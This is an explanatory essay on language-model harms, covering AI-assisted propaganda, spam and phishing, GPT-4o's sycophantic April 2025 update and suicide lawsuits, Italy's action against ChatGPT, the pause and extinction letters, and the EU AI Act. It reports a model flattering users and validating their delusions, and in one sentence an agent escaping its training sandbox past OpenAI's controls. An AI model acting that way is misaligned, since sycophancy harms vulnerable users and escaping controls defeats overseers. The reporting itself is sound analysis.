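One of the Rybar users had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on different accounts. The most popular had more than 150,000 views, on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least popular had 57 views, on an account with 827 followers. The same model wrote all the tweets at the same time, so audience size probably explains most of the difference in views.

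This supports the view that propaganda is limited by distribution rather than by the cost of writing. Propagandists could already avoid that cost by copying text. When OpenAI checked 36 articles on the website of the fake research institute, 34 were copies of other people's work. Ben Tappin, who worked on both persuasion studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, has argued that online messages differ much more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. If so, getting a message in front of people matters more than making it slightly more persuasive. Yochai Benkler objected in 2019 that a propagandist needs a story people want to believe, and that objection still applies.

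However, this argument concerns articles and posts, which one person can write for millions of readers. A conversation needs a persuader for each reader. At the £12 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid their ordinary persuaders, a 14-minute conversation cost £2.80, so a million would cost £2.8 million in wages alone. A model can hold them all at once for far less. Chatbots also already have an audience, and some of their users talk to them about politics. The companies that run the chatbots control access to this audience, which gives them influence that outside propagandists lack.

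AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can also take over some of the distribution. Anthropic found a commercial platform in Malaysia, built with Claude, that managed about a thousand fake accounts and made each look genuine before using it. The platform also profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. But Anthropic found no sign that the platform's material had spread to real communities, and rated the operation category 2.

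### Spam, phishing and impersonation

Spammers have less need of a following, because they can reach people through email addresses and website contact forms. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne found that spammers had used OpenAI's models to write a different message for each recipient. The spammers reached more than 80,000 websites in four months, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters*. The variation helped the messages get past filters that look for repeated text. In 2019, Eric Zelikman had predicted that fake public comments would have the same advantage.

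In phishing, the attacker tricks someone into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. Google (2026) reported "super-realistic phishing scams" made with AI. Anthropic described a Russian espionage group that used AI to research and register web addresses, send phishing emails and check which ones had worked. The group's targets included more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. These reports show that attackers use AI, but not how many more victims it has brought them.

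Impersonation has become a tool of fraud as well as politics. Scammers who were probably based in Cambodia used ChatGPT to pose as lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier scams, and had it make a fake bar association card. A website linked to them imitated an FBI unit. Another group advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men, in which a chatbot played a flirtatious receptionist and human workers handled the later stages. Its own records suggest the group was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. In a political case, Anthropic found that someone had cloned an activist's account to hold live conversations with his contacts in Iran.

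Models have also written abusive posts in bulk. OpenAI reported that one group of Chinese accounts had ChatGPT write batches of comments that harassed dissidents and repeated antisemitic claims, although ChatGPT refused another group's requests for personal attacks on the dissident Li Ying. Most of the posts OpenAI traced from the two groups got little or no response. But response is a poor measure of harassment, because an insult can hurt its target even if nobody else reads it.

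### How much text do machines write?

Researchers can also estimate the total amount of machine-written text, whoever wrote it and with whichever company's model. Weixin Liang and colleagues did this in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025). Their method does not judge individual documents, which detectors often get wrong. It compares the wording of a whole collection with known human and machine text. In simplified form, for a single word:

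frequency in the collection = (1 − α) × frequency in human text + α × frequency in machine text

Suppose a word appears in 1% of sentences by people, 6% of sentences by a model and 2% of sentences in a new collection. The machine-written share α is then (2 − 1) / (6 − 1), or 20%. Combining many words makes the estimate more reliable.

Liang and colleagues applied the method to texts from January 2022 to September 2024. By late 2024, language models had written or modified about 18% of the text in consumers' complaints about financial companies, up to 24% in corporate press releases, nearly 14% in United Nations press releases and just under 10% in job advertisements from small firms. The shares rose quickly after ChatGPT's release and leveled off in 2024.

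The leveling off may mean that most people who wanted to use a model already did, or that the method fails to detect text from newer models. The estimate can be too high if people start using words common in chatbot output in their own writing. It does not distinguish text that a model invented from text that it only polished. Nor does it measure honesty, since most of the people who complained about their bank presumably had a real complaint.

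These figures undermine the Middlebury researchers' idea of suspecting any network of accounts if a detector flags one or two percent of its texts, because the United Nations press office would now meet that threshold.

### How good was the forecast?

OpenAI's 2019 forecast about spam was right. By March 2022 the company was already stopping spammers who used GPT-3, and the SentinelOne case shows that varied wording gave later spammers an advantage. The predictions about phishing and impersonation were also sound, although nobody has measured how much of the damage would have happened without AI.

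OpenAI was right that language models would be used for fake news and faked posts, but if its caution over GPT-2 meant that it expected trouble soon, it was wrong about the timing. DC Weekly adopted a model more than four years after GPT-2 was announced. The leaked notes suggest why it took so long. The operators wanted a model that could rewrite a given article with a given slant, and GPT-2 could not reliably follow such instructions. This fits what Brown and colleagues expected in 2020, that malicious users would be drawn to models that were easier to steer.

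The evidence so far counts against a stronger claim, common in 2019, that large amounts of credible text would be enough to sway the public. Propagandists have produced such text in bulk, but most of what the companies traced reached few readers. OpenAI's list also left out long one-on-one conversations, which GPT-2 could not have sustained but which have proved the most persuasive use in experiments.

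## GPT-4o and the lawsuits over users' deaths

Long conversations with a chatbot can harm people even when nobody is trying to influence them. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide. Within a year the company faced about two dozen suits over suicides and other harm to users. Many concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in May 2024.

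### What the early risk lists left out

Every misuse that OpenAI listed for GPT-2 in 2019 involved someone using the model against other people, such as readers of fake articles or targets of phishing emails. The list included no harms to users themselves, and OpenAI counted "more capable dialogue agents" among the benefits. The misuses it added for GPT-3 in 2020, such as fraudulent essays and con artists' cover stories, were also directed at other people. OpenAI examined bias and energy use too, which require no bad intentions, but it did not mention that users might become attached to a chatbot, withdraw from other people or have their delusions confirmed.

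By September 2020, OpenAI's rules for customers included a promise to cut off any product that caused "physical, emotional, or psychological harm", intentionally or not, but the examples it gave were misuses such as harassment and spam. Later rules prohibited content that encourages self-harm, and by March 2022 OpenAI had built classifiers to detect it. Such a classifier can detect a message that encourages suicide, but not a long series of friendly messages after which the user stops seeing friends.

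The omission is surprising because Replika, which makes a companion chatbot, tried the GPT-3 API before the API launched, according to VentureBeat. DeepMind's 2021 list of risks did include misplaced trust in chatbots.

An early warning came from ELIZA, a program the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. It imitated a psychotherapist by rearranging the user's own words. If someone typed "You are very helpful", the program changed "you" to "I", matched the result to a pattern and put the last words into a stock reply, "What makes you think I am very helpful". If it found no keyword, it might print "Please go on". The role of therapist suited a program with almost no information about the world, because a patient who hears a therapist say "Tell me about boats" assumes there is a reason for asking.

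Weizenbaum found some people "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, according to Smithsonian magazine. He later wrote that short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' approval, whereas ELIZA's replies did not depend on what its users liked.

### The update that flattered its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users and flattered them at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that it was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". By Sunday, April 27, the company had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's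 instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI traced the problem to the way it combined rewards. InstructGPT's training had relied mainly on one reward model, but by 2025 OpenAI was scoring each answer in several ways, including whether it was correct, safe and to users' liking. In simplified form:

total reward = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + …

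Each r is a score and each w is its weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a signal based on users' ratings scores the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest answer totals 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4 and both signals stay the same, the flattering answer totals 0.72 and the honest one 0.68, so training makes flattery more probable.

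The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the causes, but the explanation is plausible, because a rating records only how a user feels about one answer at that moment and doesn't measure how they are doing a month later.

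OpenAI's tests missed the problem for a similar reason. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the automatic test results looked good. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers to questions about suicide and health. The company's procedures still had the same gap as its original list of risks for GPT-2 six years earlier.

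Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". Under OpenAI's own specification, its models were not supposed to be sycophantic. The company promised to treat such behavior as a reason to block a launch. It also acknowledged that people had begun using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier.

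### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide on April 11, two weeks before the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, so the update cannot have contributed to his death, and the suit concerns the model as it was before then.

The Raines allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts, gave him dangerous information and discouraged him from confiding in his parents, according to a summary of *Raine v. OpenAI*. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims, including negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability. Under strict liability, a family has to prove that a defective design or the lack of a necessary warning caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

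OpenAI had technology that blocked users who asked for copyrighted material, and the Raines say in their complaint that the company chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If true, this would suggest that a safer design was feasible. But blocking conversations about self-harm may leave someone in a crisis with nobody to talk to, a risk that blocking copyright requests does not carry.

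On the day of the filing, OpenAI wrote in a post that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones, when parts of the model's safety training might degrade. Two years earlier, Microsoft had blamed long sessions for Sydney's behavior.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the court in November 2025. It argued that Adam had had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms of use. The first point bears directly on whether ChatGPT caused his death. The argument about terms of use is weaker in practical terms, whatever its legal force, because a rule against discussing self-harm will not stop a desperate teenager. The referrals to help could support either side, since they show that the safeguards worked some of the time but also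 that the system repeatedly detected the danger while the conversations continued.

### The later suits

Other families and surviving users also sued. On January 30, 2026, a judge ordered that 13 California cases against OpenAI be coordinated so that evidence could be shared and common legal questions settled together, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026).

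One of these cases concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his delusions. Soelberg's estate has sued separately in federal court, alleging that the chatbot validated his belief that his mother was spying on him (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal case (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Because Adams was not the one using ChatGPT, OpenAI cannot easily argue that the victim misused its product.

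The claims have since become more varied. In June 2026 a mother alleged that ChatGPT's design had led to her daughter's suicide (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, 2026). In July a man with bipolar disorder alleged that the chatbot had encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide (Carroll, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*, 2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Later that month the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over advice about her medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). That case is more like the older problem of hallucination than a harmful relationship with a chatbot.

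The coordinated cases, in which Microsoft is also a defendant, are at an early stage, and the allegations remain unproven. In July, plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that they expected the number of suits to reach at least 50, and the litigation could last for years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

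### New safeguards and the end of GPT-4o

In September 2025 OpenAI said it would soon start sending conversations that showed acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, even if the user had selected a different model. It also introduced controls for parents. By October it had added reminders to take breaks and made emotional reliance part of its standard tests. Newer tests simulate extended conversations about mental health. In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognize a risk of self-harm or harm to others that builds up across many messages.

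OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares an updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Clinicians judged the models' answers in difficult conversations and found that the updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm, 42% fewer about emotional reliance, and 39% fewer about psychosis, mania and similar problems. OpenAI chose conversations that models were likely to fail on, so the results do not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, about as often as the contractors who had ranked InstructGPT's answers.

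When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and users protested so strongly that Altman restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. It said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but given the size of ChatGPT's audience, that could be several hundred thousand people. Some of them campaigned to keep it and described the retirement as the loss of a friend or partner.

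The protests are evidence that GPT-4o mattered to these people, but not that it was good or bad for them. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), a study of how people react when a companion chatbot changes or disappears, cites earlier research in which users described friendship and support, but some became dependent. When a company withdraws a model because it may foster dependence, the most dependent users will be the most distressed.

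### From a small percentage to a million people

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how often signs of serious distress appeared in ChatGPT conversations. The Decoder converted OpenAI's percentages into numbers of people, assuming 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
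| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The calculation for the second row is 800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000. At the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI reported in September 2026, the same rate would give 1.8 million, though the rate may have changed. Adding the rows would double-count anyone who shows more than one sign.

Rare conditions are also hard to count because, as with the detector for GPT-2's text, a large share of the flags can be wrong even if the error rate is low. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases.

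Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. In the US government's annual survey on drug use and health, more than 1% of adults typically report having made a suicide plan in the past year. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will therefore include many people in crisis, and some of them will write about it. The estimates do not show whether a conversation helped, harmed or had no effect. To measure ChatGPT's effect, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who did not use it.

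If ChatGPT responded badly to only 1% of the 1.2 million people planning suicide who use it each week, 12,000 people a week would receive a bad response.

### Does heavy use make people lonelier?

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the largest relevant experiment, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a month before the sycophantic update. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

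On average, participants became slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so either change could have had another cause, such as the season. Participants who used the chatbot longer each day ended the study lonelier, socialized less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The dependence scale includes distress at being separated from a chatbot, which many of GPT-4o's defenders later described.

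The researchers fitted models of roughly this form:

final loneliness = a + b × initial loneliness + c × daily use + effects of voice, topic, age and gender

One study of chatbot use found that participants who talked to the chatbot for longer were lonelier at the end. But the study randomly assigned only the chatbot's voice and the topic of conversation. Participants decided for themselves how long to talk, and someone whose month was going badly may have talked more because of it. Adjusting for loneliness at the start does not remove this problem. A better test would ask randomly chosen heavy users to cut back and measure whether they became less lonely.

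The random assignments produced less expected results. After adjustment for time spent, people assigned to talk about personal topics became slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. Voice users were less lonely and dependent than text users, although these differences faded with heavy use. These results give little support to a simple rule against personal conversations or expressive voices. Average use was about five minutes a day and the longest was under 28 minutes, so few participants resembled the users in the lawsuits.

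*Living with AI Companions* (September 2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. Isolation could also lead people to seek AI companionship. *Disrupted Companionship* cites a study in which people with smaller social networks were more likely to use a chatbot mainly for companionship.

### Reports of "AI psychosis"

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions. Since 2025 doctors and journalists have used "AI psychosis" for cases in which delusions appeared or worsened during intensive chatbot use. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a vulnerable user's beliefs interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and hallucinations. For example, a chatbot might agree with a user's suspicion and add an invented detail, and the user might return with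 a stronger suspicion.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Shah and Morrin had excerpts from the conversations, which are better evidence than a patient's recollection. But they attribute the psychosis to substance use, and nobody can tell how it would have developed without the chatbot.

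*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* searched the health records of a large American medical provider. Among patients with a psychosis diagnosis, 0.013%, or about one in 7,700, had records in which a chatbot seemed to have worsened their symptoms. Such cases were most common in patients having their first episode. The study says this figure "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07%, but OpenAI's figure is a share of all ChatGPT users, not of patients with psychosis.

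The true share could be much higher, because doctors may not ask about chatbots or write down the answers. The study found many cases after GPT-4o's release, but ChatGPT was also gaining users during that period and doctors were hearing more about the problem. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, concludes that AI-associated psychosis is not an established diagnosis and that the evidence cannot show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

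### People who say a chatbot helped them

Many users report that chatbots help them. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. It helped more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, however, texting daily with a randomly assigned person reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot. The human pairs had first met briefly in person, which may have helped.

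Some users credit a chatbot with keeping them alive. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, published in 2024, 3% said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. These accounts should be treated with the same caution as the allegations in the lawsuits, because in both cases nobody can observe what would have happened without the chatbot.

The evidence is stronger for chatbots built for treatment. In March 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, a chatbot they had trained on therapy dialogues written for the purpose. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either to use it for four weeks or to wait. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by 51% on average, considerably more than in the waiting group. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in if someone was in danger. The trial compared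 Therabot with no treatment, so it does not show that the chatbot works as well as a therapist, or that a general chatbot would be safe without such supervision.

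## Italy's ban, the open letters and the EU AI Act

In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI had launched it without checking users' ages. That spring, thousands of people signed a letter asking laboratories to stop training stronger models, and the European Parliament rewrote the draft AI Act, which had barely covered chatbots. Until then, mostly researchers and AI companies had argued about the risks of language models.

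### The order against ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers. Ten days later, the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI then blocked Italian users.

The Garante relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European Union law from 2016 that does not mention language models. The law requires anyone who handles personal data to have a legal basis, such as the person's consent, a contract with them, or a "legitimate interest" that their rights do not outweigh. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) summarizes the Garante's four findings. The Garante and OpenAI's managers met by video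 on April 5, and six days later the authority set conditions for lifting the order. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine measures, most of which match the findings.

| What the Garante found in March | What it required in April |
|---|---|
| OpenAI did not tell people it was collecting their data | A notice about the training, for users and non-users, with a link that users could read before signing up |
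| It had no proper legal basis for training on the data | Consent or legitimate interest as the basis for using customers' data, not a contract, and ways to object |
| ChatGPT gave wrong information about people | A way to have errors corrected or, if that was technically impossible, the data erased |
| Nothing kept out children under 13 | A question about age on first use, and a plan for proper age checks by May 31 |

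The third finding made hallucination a legal problem. A company can correct a wrong address in a customer database, but a language model has no entry for each person. It generates statements about people the same way it generates any other text, which is presumably why the Garante allowed erasure as an alternative to correction.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28. OpenAI told Reuters that it had "addressed or clarified" the issues, according to Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023). The company had expanded its privacy policy, added a way to ask for inaccurate information to be erased, and given users a form to keep their conversations out of training. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI applied its changes across Europe.

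In four weeks, one national authority had used an existing law to obtain changes across Europe. But a child could get past the first age check by typing a false age, and a form for objecting to data use does little for people who don't know that a company has collected their data. The Garante therefore also demanded an information campaign in the Italian media, which led to a further dispute.

### A fine and its annulment

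The Garante continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision it published on December 20, 2024. *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) puts the fine at 1.58% of the company's worldwide turnover for 2023, implying turnover of about €950 million.

The Garante found that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a legal basis for training before it launched ChatGPT. The company had also informed people poorly, failed to check ages and reported the March leak only to the Irish authority. It had run the information campaign without agreeing on the content with the Garante. OpenAI answered that it had not expected so many users and had not targeted Italy, since the service was at first available only in English. Its executives have described the launch in similar terms, but underestimating its audience did not exempt the company from the law in the countries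 where people used ChatGPT.

The Garante fined OpenAI but left Ireland to decide two of the questions that matter most for language models: whether legitimate interest can justify training on personal data, and whether ChatGPT's false statements about people violate the GDPR's accuracy rule. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" system, a company with an establishment in an EU country deals mainly with that country's authority. The Irish authority recognized OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as such an establishment on February 15, 2024. The Garante kept the violations it considered complete by then and sent Ireland those it considered ongoing.

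OpenAI challenged the decision. In March 2025, a judge suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On March 18, 2026, the Court of Rome annulled the whole decision because the Garante had lost its authority over the case (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The judge relied on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the company sets up an establishment in the EU before a final decision. OpenAI's Irish establishment was recognized nine months before the Garante decided. The judge did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

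Christakis and Monga's *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) argues that the court took the case away from Italy without showing that Ireland could punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had any establishment there. The article gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company without an EU establishment, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating. If DeepSeek opened an EU office and had it recognized a month before the first fine, every pending case would fall. The court did have a practical argument, since authorities often disagree about whether a violation is complete or ongoing, and a company should be able to tell which authority is in charge. But if Christakis and Monga are right, the rule rewards companies that launch first and open a European office later. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority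 fine* (2026) ends with the annulment.

### The call for a six-month pause

Two days before the Garante's order, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signers asked all laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before the letter.

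The signers wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that included all the main developers. If the laboratories did not agree to one quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They proposed that developers and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety rules requiring systems to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". They also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, labels for machine-made content, and liability for harm. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had suggested that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and the signers said that point was "now".

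Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures on the day after publication. The signers included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, and EleutherAI co-founder Connor Leahy, who now ran the AI company Conjecture. Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, also signed. The total later passed 31,000. Some early names were false because the letter had circulated on social media before its planned release and pranksters had added names, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

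The first work the letter cited as evidence of risk was "Stochastic Parrots". In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as labels for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They objected to phrases such as "powerful digital minds", which in their view made people trust chatbots too much and drew attention away from the companies responsible for the chatbots. They traced the letter to longtermism, a school of thought that gives great moral weight to the distant future. The harms they wanted to discuss were the use of people's work without permission, the exploitation of workers who filter disturbing text, and the concentration of power in a few companies. They asked for laws requiring developers to disclose their training data and model designs,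 and wanted the people AI affects most, including immigrants, artists and gig workers, to have a say.

Gebru and colleagues went too far in writing that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, since the liability and audits it called for would help people harmed by existing products. But they identified a real weakness in the proposed pause, which covered only systems stronger than GPT-4. It would not have affected GPT-4, which was already on sale, or the older model Italy had just acted against.

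Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Since OpenAI kept the model's size secret, a rival that wanted to stay below the limit could not have known where it was. Reuters also reported that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agreed that misinformation, lost work and safety deserved attention, but thought the letter described the wrong dangers. On misinformation, they worried more about people relying on inaccurate tools than about floods of propaganda. Later evidence mostly supports them on this point. The propaganda that OpenAI and Anthropic traced to their models seldom reached many readers, while Stack Overflow's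 moderators had already dealt with thousands of wrong answers from well-meaning users.

### One sentence about extinction

On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a much shorter statement. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio, fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post announcing the text, notes that no one from Meta's leadership did.

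Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had not signed the pause letter. The new statement did not commit its signatories to any specific action, so people who disagreed about remedies could all sign it. The signatures were good evidence that many leading researchers took the risk seriously, but the statement gave legislators little guidance.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks of a technology usually come from the people who control it. During the debate over GPT-2, Howard had already asked who benefits when a model is withheld. Leaving advanced AI to a few licensed companies can seem sensible if the main danger is extinction, but it would make things worse if the main danger is concentrated power.

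Others doubted that AI posed a risk of extinction. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI research group Google Brain, welcomed what he called a sensible alternative to the extinction story. But in *Existential Risk?* (2023) he wrote that he felt an ethical duty to keep an open mind, partly because he respected some of the people who disagreed with him, and that he would interview several of them. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argued that unknowns multiply so fast in long-range forecasts that planning around them is impractical. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* listed wrongful arrests, defamation and deepfake pornography as harms already happening.

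The argument about forecasts is a good reason to distrust detailed plans for a distant future. It is a weaker reason to ignore the danger, because someone who can't predict what a technology will do can't know that it will be safe. Some of what seemed hypothetical in 2023 has since happened on a small scale. In 2026, for example, an agent got past OpenAI's controls and broke out of its training sandbox, though the incident was far from an extinction.

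### Who slowed down?

No leading laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so a six-month pause might have had little effect on the company's plans. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Competition among the laboratories, which ChatGPT had intensified, left each with little reason to pause alone.

Governments reacted more than the companies did. In October 2023, US President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report on the largest training runs. A few days later, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England, and the British government founded an institute to test advanced models. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The letters probably helped put extinction on these governments'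 agenda, but officials had also seen GPT-4, and nobody can separate the two influences.

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* went much further than its earlier request for a six-month pause. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The institute counts about 134,000 signatures.

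By 2026 some of the calls came from inside the companies. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, which Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejected a general pause but proposed laws that would require outside testing and let governments block risky training. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

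The 2026 proposals were more specific than the 2023 letter, and at least one company, Anthropic, accepted a delay before its rivals did. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The old suspicion about motives also returned. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself.

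### A law built around intended uses

The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when GPT-3 was available only through a waiting list. The draft sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, the use for which the provider designs and sells a system. It banned a few uses, such as governments scoring citizens, and listed others as high-risk, including hiring, credit decisions, exam grading and police work. Providers of systems for these high-risk uses would have to manage risks, check their data and keep records. A chatbot outside those areas would mainly have to tell people they were talking to a machine.

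This approach suits a classifier, which has one purpose, but a general text generator has no single intended use. If a software company had built a hiring tool on GPT-3, the 2021 draft would have placed the duties on that company, even though it had never seen the training data and could not alter the model. OpenAI had access to both but would have had few duties. Treating every general model as high-risk because somebody might use it for hiring would have burdened developers whose customers used it only for low-risk tasks, such as writing recipes.

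EU governments had noticed the problem before ChatGPT. In 2022 France proposed rules for general-purpose systems while leading the negotiations in the Council, where the governments meet. The Council adopted its position on December 6, six days after ChatGPT's launch and too soon for the chatbot to have inspired it. It wanted to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes, but left the details for later.

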